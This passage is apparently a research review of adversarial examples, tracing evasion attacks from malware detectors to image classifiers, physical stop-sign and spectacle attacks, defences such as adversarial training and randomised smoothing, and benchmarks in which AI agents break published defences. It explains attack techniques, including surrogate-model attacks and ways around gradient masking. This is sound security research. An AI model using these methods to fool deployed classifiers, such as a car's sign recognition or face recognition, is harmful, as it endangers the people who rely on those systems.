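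Evasion was only slightly less likely when the attacker used a surrogate instead of the real model, even though the surrogate was trained on just 100 files with labels obtained from the target. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, credits this work with the first evidence that nonlinear malware detectors are vulnerable to evasion.

### Imperceptible changes to photographs

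A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. Deep networks, which have many layers, had become the best image classifiers by 2013, but it was hard to say what the numbers inside them meant. Researchers had tried to find out by taking one of these numbers, called a unit, and collecting the images that made it largest. These images often shared a feature, such as a round stroke in a handwritten digit.

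Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that random combinations of units gave groups of images as coherent as those given by single units, which cast doubt on interpreting units one by one. They also examined how a network's label responds to small changes in an image. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues expected that changing the label would require visible alterations, for example to the background or the object's structure.

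For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, they looked for the smallest change r that would produce a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, so they minimised c‖r‖ + ℓ(x + r, l), where ℓ is the loss with respect to the wrong label l and c sets how much the size of the change counts. They searched for a suitable c.

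This worked for every network they studied and every image they tried. One of the networks was AlexNet, which sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. They showed a set of randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly before they were altered and "ostrich" after changes too small to see. The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

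Random noise was far less harmful than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, the classifier was still right 51% of the time when noise made the digits hardly readable to a person. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Linear classifiers could also be fooled. A lightly regularised one for MNIST failed on every image after an average distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers. A very heavy penalty on large weights raised the linear classifier's figure to 0.14, but it then misclassified 20% of unaltered digits.

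These results were hard to reconcile with the networks' high accuracy on new images. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a point picked at random is almost never rational. Adversarial examples might likewise lie close to almost every image but hardly ever appear in a test set.

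### Smallest change or greatest confidence

Biggio and colleagues had fixed the size of the change and lowered the score as far as possible, while Szegedy and colleagues had fixed the label and looked for the smallest change that produced it. Suppose a malicious file scores 3, the detector flags anything at or above 0, and each unit of change lowers the score by 1. The smallest successful change is just over 3 units and leaves the file barely below the threshold, so a defender who lowers the threshold to −0.5 will catch it. An attacker allowed 10 units of change could lower the score to −7 and still evade the new threshold. The extra margin also helps an attacker using a surrogate model, because the target's boundary will be in a slightly different place.

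Biggio and Roli argue that finding the smallest change that fools a model is suited to studying the model's sensitivity, but that a security test should assume the attacker changes the input as much as the test allows. The tester can then raise that limit step by step and plot how far accuracy falls. The average smallest change does not provide this information, because an average of 5 units could mean that every file needs 5, or that half need 1 and the other half 9.

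This criticism applies more to the average than to the method. An attacker can fool a known model on an input exactly when the smallest successful change fits within the attacker's budget, so a list of the smallest change for every input would produce the same plot. The choice of method matters more when the attacker does not know the exact model or the defender can adjust it, as is usually the case in practice. Both methods also rely on approximate searches, which can miss harmful changes.

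### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks can be fooled because they are too linear. Others had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Take a linear score w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ and an attacker who may change each input by at most ε. A set of changes η adds Σ wᵢηᵢ to the score. Each term in this sum is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, and it then equals ε|wᵢ|. The best attack is therefore η = ε sign(w), which raises the score by

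ε Σ |wᵢ| = εmn

where n is the number of inputs and m is the mean absolute weight.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If each input changes by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score, and the mean absolute weight is 0.01, the score rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel out. With weights of equal size, the typical change in the score is then 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03, nearly 400 times smaller. In a model that converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a rise of 10.5 could take a label's score from −5 to 5.5, and its probability from below 1% to above 99%.

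Deep networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make training easier. For a small change η, the loss J rises by approximately η·∇ₓJ, where ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the input. The gradient takes the place of the weights, and the same argument gives

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's parameters and y is the right label. This is the fast gradient sign method. It requires only one gradient computation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to run a lengthy search for each image.

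The best-known example in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a photograph of a panda. They changed each pixel value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, they used a much larger change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This change is visible, but people can still read the digits because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank. The error rate was 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, a type of deep network, whose average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

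The single-step attack is crude, though, and making its perturbation budget sixteen times larger barely helped. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives ImageNet error rates of about 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels.

The success of such a simple method supports the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image steadily in the direction given by the method and found that the wrong labels persisted over a wide range. The label should have kept switching back and forth if adversarial examples were scattered finely among other inputs, as the rational numbers are among the reals. They also tested radial basis function (RBF) networks, which are much less linear and respond strongly only to inputs near a learned centre. The attack still caused an error rate of 55.4%, but the average confidence in the wrong answers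 was only 1.2%.

However, the formula εmn does not imply that many inputs alone make a model vulnerable. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples n, but a classifier could spread the same evidence over the extra pixels using weights a quarter of the size, and the attack would be no stronger. Vulnerability therefore depends heavily on the weights learned in training. Researchers have continued to look for explanations, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cites five attempts from 2018 and 2019 alone.

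The fast method also made it practical to defend networks by training them on adversarial examples, which Szegedy and colleagues had tried only on a small scale.

### Transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether an attack fitted to one network's parameters would also work on other networks. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the other. They then altered the test images just enough for A to misclassify every one, and tested B and C on them.

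| Alteration to the test images | Error of B (same data as A, different layer sizes) | Error of C (different data, same layer sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A (average size 0.062) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transferred poorly, especially to the network with different training data. When they were enlarged by a little over 50%, they fooled B almost every time, which supports the view that an attacker should go past the decision boundary. Transfer was still uneven, and enlarged examples built on C fooled A only 27% of the time.

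Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by the similarity of what models learn. If two models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, a direction that causes errors in one should cause errors in the other, and the errors should be the same. To test this, they generated adversarial examples on a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models. When a linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. The linear explanation predicts this difference, though Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that it does not account for every shared mistake.

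Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured how well adversarial examples transferred between all pairs of several machine learning techniques, not just between neural networks, and attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. In related work, Papernot and others attacked a deep network hosted by the company MetaMind without knowing its structure or training data. They trained a surrogate on a few images labelled by the service, then used it to generate new inputs that would reveal more about the target's decision boundary. They had the service label those too, and retrained the surrogate.

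*Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) criticises these early studies for not considering how an attack's properties affect transfer. In the table above, a moderate change in size raised C's error rate from 5.9% to 43%, which suggests that the omission is serious.

### Printed photographs, spectacles and road signs

In the image experiments described so far, researchers fed altered files directly into the model. An attacker usually cannot do this when the system takes its input from a camera, and printing and photographing an image might erase such small changes. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether the attack would still work. They printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone in normal indoor light,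 cropped the photographs automatically and gave them to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier.

They compared the fast gradient sign method with two iterative methods, which change each pixel by one brightness level per step and stay within the budget. The basic version raises the loss on the correct label. The "least likely class" version moves the image towards the label the model gives the lowest probability, so that the mistake is serious, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane. These are the results for a budget of 16 brightness levels and 102 random images per method.

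| Method | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of altered prints | Accuracy on photographs of clean prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The attack that worked best on image files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods like this one rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. Some of the errors were also minor. With the fast method, the right label was still among the model's five best guesses for 67.7% of the photographs. But the researchers had not designed the changes to survive being photographed, so a more specialised attack would probably do better. Some of the prints also fooled a phone app that ran a different model.

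Mahmood Sharif and colleagues designed their attack on face recognition to work through a camera. They confined the changes to a pair of spectacle frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, but allowed those pixels to change a great deal. In digital tests, the altered frames always prevented the system from recognising the wearer. They also made the wearer pass for a randomly chosen person in about 92% of attempts against a network that recognised 2,622 celebrities, and in every attempt against two smaller networks.

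For the physical version, the researchers optimised a single pattern over many photographs of the wearer, penalising abrupt colour changes and colours that the printer could not reproduce. They printed the pattern on glossy paper and fixed it to real eyeglass frames. Three of the researchers volunteered as wearers and stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, counted the spectacles as a successful physical attack but noted how little the conditions had varied. They chose road signs because a car sees them from constantly changing distances and angles. Their method looks for a change δ that minimises

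λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + the average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

The mask M confines the change to sticker-shaped areas of the sign, and λ sets how heavily the size of the change is penalised. NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term is the loss with respect to the attacker's chosen label y*, averaged over images xᵢ of the sign under different conditions. Tᵢ shifts and rotates the stickers to fit each image. The images included real photographs and artificially altered ones.

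They trained two classifiers, one on 17 types of American sign and the other on German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones. For the stationary tests they photographed a stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. For the moving tests they drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, filming with a phone, and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier classified the stop sign as the chosen speed limit sign.

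| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Success when stationary | Success when driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | not tested |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The attacker had full access to the classifiers, and the researchers cropped each image by hand so that the sign was positioned as the attack required. With looser, partly random cropping, the average success rate of the art stickers fell to 70% against the American classifier and 60% against the German one.

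A car also has to find the sign, using a detector that locates objects in a whole scene as well as labelling them. Eykholt and colleagues shared their data with critics who tested the signs on detectors and published *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their attack had since fooled a detector called YOLO.

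*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a similar earlier exchange, in which Lu and colleagues argued that physical attacks would rarely survive realistic changes in viewing conditions, and two other teams soon demonstrated attacks that did. Lu and colleagues' results held only for the attacks available at the time. The two teams attacked models they could inspect and did not test a complete driving system, which might combine several frames before deciding what to do.

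### Did the field begin in 2004 or 2014?

Biggio and Roli argue that dating the field to 2014 has had practical drawbacks, because researchers working on deep networks rediscovered much that was already known. The attack on PDF detectors appeared at a conference in September 2013, three months before Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper, and it used gradients against nonlinear classifiers, including a neural network. It also used a surrogate, the method that later made black-box attacks on deep networks possible. A later attack on image classifiers used the same procedure of taking repeated steps and returning to the permitted region. Biggio and Roli also see a forerunner of adversarial training in the work of Dalvi and colleagues, who adjusted their spam filter to simulated attacks in 2004.

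Some deep-learning researchers acknowledge this earlier work. Kurakin and colleagues cite both the 2004 spam paper and the 2013 PDF paper, and Nicholas Carlini (2018) put the PDF paper first in a reading list for newcomers to evasion attacks. Other papers still start the history with images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, for example, credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first empirical observation of the phenomenon.

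That credit is defensible if "the phenomenon" means errors caused by changes that people cannot see. Imperceptibility had no real equivalent in spam or malware, where the attacker only has to keep the message readable or the program working. Biggio and colleagues altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a classifier labeled it a 7, but the changes were visible. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, although Biggio and Roli describe the demonstration as the first adversarial example on MNIST against a nonlinear algorithm. The 2013 paper tested nonlinear classifiers only on PDF files.

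The models were also larger than those attacked before. The neural network in the PDF study had a single hidden layer and about 100 inputs, whereas AlexNet was among the best image classifiers of its day. The transfer results also went further. Biggio and colleagues had trained their surrogates with the same type of algorithm as the target and with labels from the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples could transfer between networks with different layer sizes and no training images in common, which suggested that the weakness came from something the networks shared rather than from chance features of one training run.

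Biggio and Roli are right that the field did not begin in 2014, but their case is weaker where they treat the image findings as a rediscovery. Few people in computer security were surprised when earlier work showed that a determined opponent could evade a classifier. But that work had not shown that the most accurate image classifiers available would mislabel pictures that looked unchanged to people.

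## What defences for image models achieved

Researchers have proposed hundreds of ways to protect image classifiers, and many failed as soon as someone designed an attack for them. A defence protects an image only if no change that the threat model allows makes the classifier mislabel it. One successful attack shows that the defence fails on that image, but a failed attack proves little, because a better one may exist. Measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack, is therefore only an upper limit on the true figure.

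Testing with a weak attack can make this limit look impossibly high. In 2015 Uri Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they tested only the fast gradient sign method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier could then be right more than 10% of the time on ten equally common labels.

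The attack also has to suit the defence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined a defence that replaced each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it before classifying the image. When they attacked the network without this blur and then blurred the altered images, 80% no longer fooled it. But averaging is the kind of weighted sum that a network layer computes, so they treated the blur as an extra first layer and ran the same attack on the whole system. On average, the changes needed were no larger than those that fool an undefended network. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence is called an adaptive attack, and a claim that a defence works is credible only if the defence withstands such an attack or comes with a proof.

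### Adversarial training

The most durable defence has been to train the network on attacks. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as

min over θ of E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ]

This is the expected loss L on the worst allowed version of each input, minimised over the network's weights θ, where S is the set of allowed changes δ. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. If the loss is small even at the maximum, no allowed change can fool the network.

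Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches the same way as the 2013 attack on PDF detectors. One of their test sets was CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. On these images, the attack could change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

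To train on a photograph of a cat, the algorithm first changes every pixel at random within the allowed limit. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss. A pixel with an original value of 120 might start at 123, move to 125 and 127, and then stop at the limit of 128. After seven such moves, the algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, which is still labelled "cat". It repeats the attack from scratch the next time the photograph comes up, because the weights have changed. With seven extra gradient computations, each training step takes roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

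The worst change δ shifts whenever the weights do, so it is not obvious that this procedure solves the outer problem. But by Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, the gradient can be computed with δ held fixed, because moving δ slightly at a maximum has almost no effect on the loss. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for deep networks, but the loss under attack fell steadily in the experiments.

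The larger worry is that PGD might miss changes that raise the loss much more. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The experiment is good evidence but not a proof, and the guarantee in the formula requires the true maximum.

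Their larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. These are the results after adversarial training.

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD examples built on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Someone who tested only transferred examples would have concluded that the network was almost immune. On MNIST's handwritten digits, accuracy stayed above 89% under the strongest attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

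Training against the single-step fast gradient sign method took less computation than training against PGD, but it failed when large perturbations were allowed. The method produces such a narrow range of adversarial examples that the network learned to recognise those and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task with ordinary training.

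### Randomised smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the label. The best-known method that works on large networks is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel of each copy, runs an ordinary classifier f on the copies and returns the most common label.

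Suppose f returns "cat" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then returns "cat" for every image within a distance

R = σ z(p)

of the original. Distance here is the length ‖δ‖₂ that Szegedy and colleagues minimised, and z(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.99, z(p) is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16.

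The proof considers the worst possible f, the one for which "cat" loses its majority after the smallest change to the image. Among all classifiers that return "cat" for 99% of the noisy copies, this one has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the change. The boundary must lie 2.33σ from the original image for 99% of the noisy copies to fall on the "cat" side, so "cat" keeps its majority until the image has moved that far. With any other f that returns "cat" for 99% of the copies, however irregular, "cat" keeps its majority for at least the same distance.

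The label is guaranteed to stay the same within the certified radius whatever the attacker knows, but it may still be wrong. The defender also has to estimate p by sampling. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the defender can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. Raising σ extends the radius but adds more noise to the image, which lowers accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, meaning that 49% of the test images were labelled correctly and provably kept that label under any change smaller than 0.5 in Euclidean distance. That radius is small, since a change of 0.5 spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224 colour image alters each number by a third of one brightness level. Tests on ImageNet usually allow every number to change by up to 4 levels, which gives a distance of up to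 about 6.1.

### Detecting adversarial images

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial images instead of labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was in place. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

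One detection method trained the network to assign an extra label to adversarial images. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of the images from an attack not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the network with the extra label and succeeded every time, with an average change to the image of 2.26, compared with 2.05 without the extra label. Another method measured how typical an image's internal features were of its assigned label, on the assumption that adversarial images would be less typical. On CIFAR-10, the altered image scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

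The detector that held up best ran each image through the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off, and rejected images whose label was unstable. It looked sound after the first adaptive attack on it, when it still caught 60% of the adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's failure to the function it optimised, which varied too widely in scale for the search to work. They replaced it with the sum of the losses over several fixed choices of units to switch off, and then succeeded 98% of the time. The changes to CIFAR-10 images had to be about five times larger than before but were still invisible.

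### Hidden gradients

Gradient masking can defeat attacks that follow the gradient by making the gradient useless, even if the network is as easy to fool as before. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. Pixel values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the gradient is zero and a simple attack has no direction to follow. But 105 becomes 112, so an attacker who raises the pixel from 100 to 105 changes the network's input by 16. Without the defence, the same change would alter the input by only 5.

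The attacker can get around the rounding by applying it when computing the label but ignoring it when computing the gradient. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the general technique, backward pass differentiable approximation, which substitutes a smooth function for any step that has no usable gradient. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as the road-sign attack averaged over viewing conditions.

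Masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examines classifiers for voting data that often give their answers a probability of exactly 1. If the right label's score leads by 20 points, the other label's probability is about two in a billion, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the right label's probability to 1. The loss is then zero, and the computed gradient can be zero too. Calculating the loss from the raw scores instead of the probabilities solved the problem.

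In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that were claimed to resist white-box attacks but had not been proven to do so. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two approaches that survived.

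Designers responded by testing their defences more thoroughly, with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested this way by their designers rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke every one, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a baseline model without the defence. They contacted the designers of all thirteen. One group did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

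The attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that did not track whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search could have ended on an image that did not fool the model. One defence deliberately masked gradients by keeping only the largest outputs in each layer and setting the rest to zero, which made the network's output jump when the image changed slightly. Tramèr and colleagues recommend black-box attacks for functions like this, because such attacks need only the outputs. Several designers had combined their method with adversarial training and claimed extra protection, but many of the combinations turned out weaker than adversarial training alone. Defences for graph models later followed a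 similar pattern.

At least one recent alternative has kept most of its accuracy under attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct an image to remove the attacker's changes. One compression model did well until the attacker used substitute gradients, and then its accuracy collapsed. Another, which produces more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. However, when the attacker could change brightness by up to 16 levels, substitute gradients sometimes worked better than the true ones, which suggests that some gradient masking remains.

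### Robust accuracy on standard tests

Researchers usually compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. AutoAttack cannot adapt to each defence, so RobustBench excludes types of model that would merely disable gradient-based attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of RobustBench's adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model in each category, and "clean" means accuracy on unaltered images.

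| Images and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change each pixel by up to 8 levels. Under that limit, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 45.8% to 75.28%, and the newer figure comes from a stronger test. An ordinary network scores about zero. The best model still misclassifies a quarter of the images under attack, most of which it would otherwise get right. Progress on the leaderboard also seems to have stalled, as its newest model dates from 2024.

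At the per-pixel budgets, the most robust models trail the best ordinary ones in clean accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. This comparison overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models also have different designs and some were trained on far more data. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same design, the average gap was 8.5 points. On CIFAR-10 it was 7.9 points, although Bunzel found an exact match for only 41 of the 98 models.

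Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is avoidable. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is inherent, because some features predict the right label most of the time, yet an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change. A robust model has to ignore these features, so it loses the accuracy an ordinary model gains from them. Others think better training or a better definition of robustness could allow a model to be both accurate and robust. The gap on CIFAR-10 has narrowed, and a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one has the smallest gap at 8/255, 4.27 points.

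### How far to trust the attacks

All of these figures depend on the quality of the attacks. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations and found that only a few consistently did well. As Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, the benchmark gives each attack the same number of queries to a network. It plots the network's accuracy under each attack against perturbation size, then combines the lowest points that any attack reached into a best-known curve. An attack's optimality score is 100% if its curve matches the best-known one, and falls the further its curve lies above it.

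The same attack could score very differently in different software libraries. APGD, an improved form of PGD that AutoAttack also uses, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in AdvLib and 26% in ART. A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the comparison did better. Cinà and colleagues attribute the differences between libraries to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A designer who relied on the weaker version could overestimate a network's robustness.

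Measured robustness to attacks that can change only a few pixels also still depends on which attack the tester chooses. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) runs several of these attacks on the same models and counts the images on which one attack succeeds and another fails.

### AI agents as attackers

More than thirty peer-reviewed defences have failed under later analysis, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). Experts have limited time to test defences, and breaking a single one has become too routine to count as research. The paper tests whether AI agents could take over the work. An agent receives a paper describing a defence, along with its code, and has to produce images that defeat the defence.

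To assemble the test, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 that presented distinct defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it depended on outdated software. They got 51 implementations from 46 papers working, and added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course.

The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, although the two did almost equally well on the exercises (79% and 75%). The agents do not seem to have succeeded by remembering published attacks, since giving earlier agents the paper that showed how to break a defence barely helped them.

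Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The 2025 results contradict a strict reading of that claim, and they probably understate what agents can do now, because they came from models that are more than a year old. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new attack algorithms that outperformed earlier ones, though against language models rather than image classifiers. *Claudini* proposes that attacks by agents become the minimum test for any new defence.

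## Why images drew most of the research

Most published attacks on machine learning models target models that process images. The best available count comes from the dataset of published attacks used by *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a system for ranking the security risks to a machine learning model. Computer vision, which deals with images and video, accounts for 56% of the publications in that dataset, cybersecurity for 21%, and text, speech, communication networks and everything else for the remaining 23%. The number of vision papers rose sharply from 2017 and peaked in 2021. During those years, there were about three times as many papers on vision as on cybersecurity, and ten times as many as on language.

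Shapira and colleagues built the dataset by searching academic databases for combinations of attack types and application areas. They kept papers published since 2010 in a chosen list of leading conferences and journals, and used GPT-4o to extract the details of each attack. A manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. Extraction errors probably matter little for the count by field, since a language model is unlikely to mistake a paper on road signs for one on malware. The choice of venues matters more, because a list with more vision conferences would produce more vision papers. The dataset also leaves out papers that describe no attack. The 56% is therefore rough, but a lead of nearly three to one over the next field is probably too large to come from the choice of venues alone.

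Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples grew from more than 1,000 in November 2019 to 13,697 in September 2025, when he stopped updating it. That is an average of roughly 2,200 new papers a year. The 2021 peak in vision papers therefore does not mean that the whole field shrank afterwards.

Waseda University's *New pages* announced an automatic continuation of Carlini's list. A classifier trained on his entries scores new preprints by the words they use, and the continuation includes every paper that scores at least 40%. By 1 September 2026 it had added 2,806 papers. Judging by their titles, the 226 papers from August 2026 divide roughly as follows.

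| Subject, judging by the title | Papers |
|---|---|
| Language models and agents built on them | about 88 |
| Images, including models that combine images with text | about 55 |
| Graphs | 5 |
| Recommender systems | 1 |
| Other data, or none named | about 77 |

By this count, papers on language models now outnumber those on images, but the result depends on the cutoff. Of the 40 papers that Waseda University's classifier scored at 90% or more, about 15 concern images and about five concern language models. The image count is also too low, because many papers with general titles report experiments on images. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) found in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* that even at general machine learning conferences, most papers on attacks and defences tested them on vision models. The single recommender paper may be an undercount too, since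 the classifier was trained on a list of adversarial example papers and much of the work on recommenders concerns fake training data.

### Comparing images with other data

Surveys tend to explain the focus on images only in passing. Some describe a convenient property of images without linking it to the number of papers, so the link is an inference. One test of each reason is whether it also applies to speech, malware or tabular data (rows of named columns, such as loan applications), all of which have drawn much less research.

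| | Images | Speech | Malware | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the input change in tiny steps? | Yes | Yes | Rarely | In some columns |
| Does a small change keep the right answer? | Almost always | Almost always | Only if the program still works | Depends on the column |
| How does a person check the result? | By looking | By listening | By running it | By expert judgment |

Akhtar and colleagues trace the rise of deep learning in computer vision to 2012, when AlexNet set a record on ImageNet by a wide margin. Image classifiers became some of the most admired models of the time, so a flaw in them interested many researchers. This helps explain why images drew more attention than malware or tabular data, where deep networks mattered less, but not why they drew more than speech, since speech recognition adopted deep networks around the same time. The timing also fits only loosely,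 because the surge in vision papers came five years after AlexNet.

Images suit gradient-based attacks because pixel values can change in small steps. If a pixel value goes from 120 to 121, the gradient predicts fairly well how the model's output will change. Text has no intermediate steps between words such as "pay" and "play", so a gradient can only indicate which replacement might work. Gradients can still be useful with discrete data. The 2013 attack on PDF detectors, for example, used them to choose changes to keyword counts.

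Malware poses a further difficulty, known as the inverse feature mapping problem. An attacker who has found feature values that fool the detector must still build a working program with those values. Images hardly require this step, because the pixels are both the features and the picture. Sound recordings, like images, are lists of numbers that can be changed in tiny steps. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that small changes to a recording could make a speech transcription model transcribe it incorrectly. The altered audio was 99% similar to the original. Gradient-based attacks therefore suit images better than text or malware, but not better than speech.

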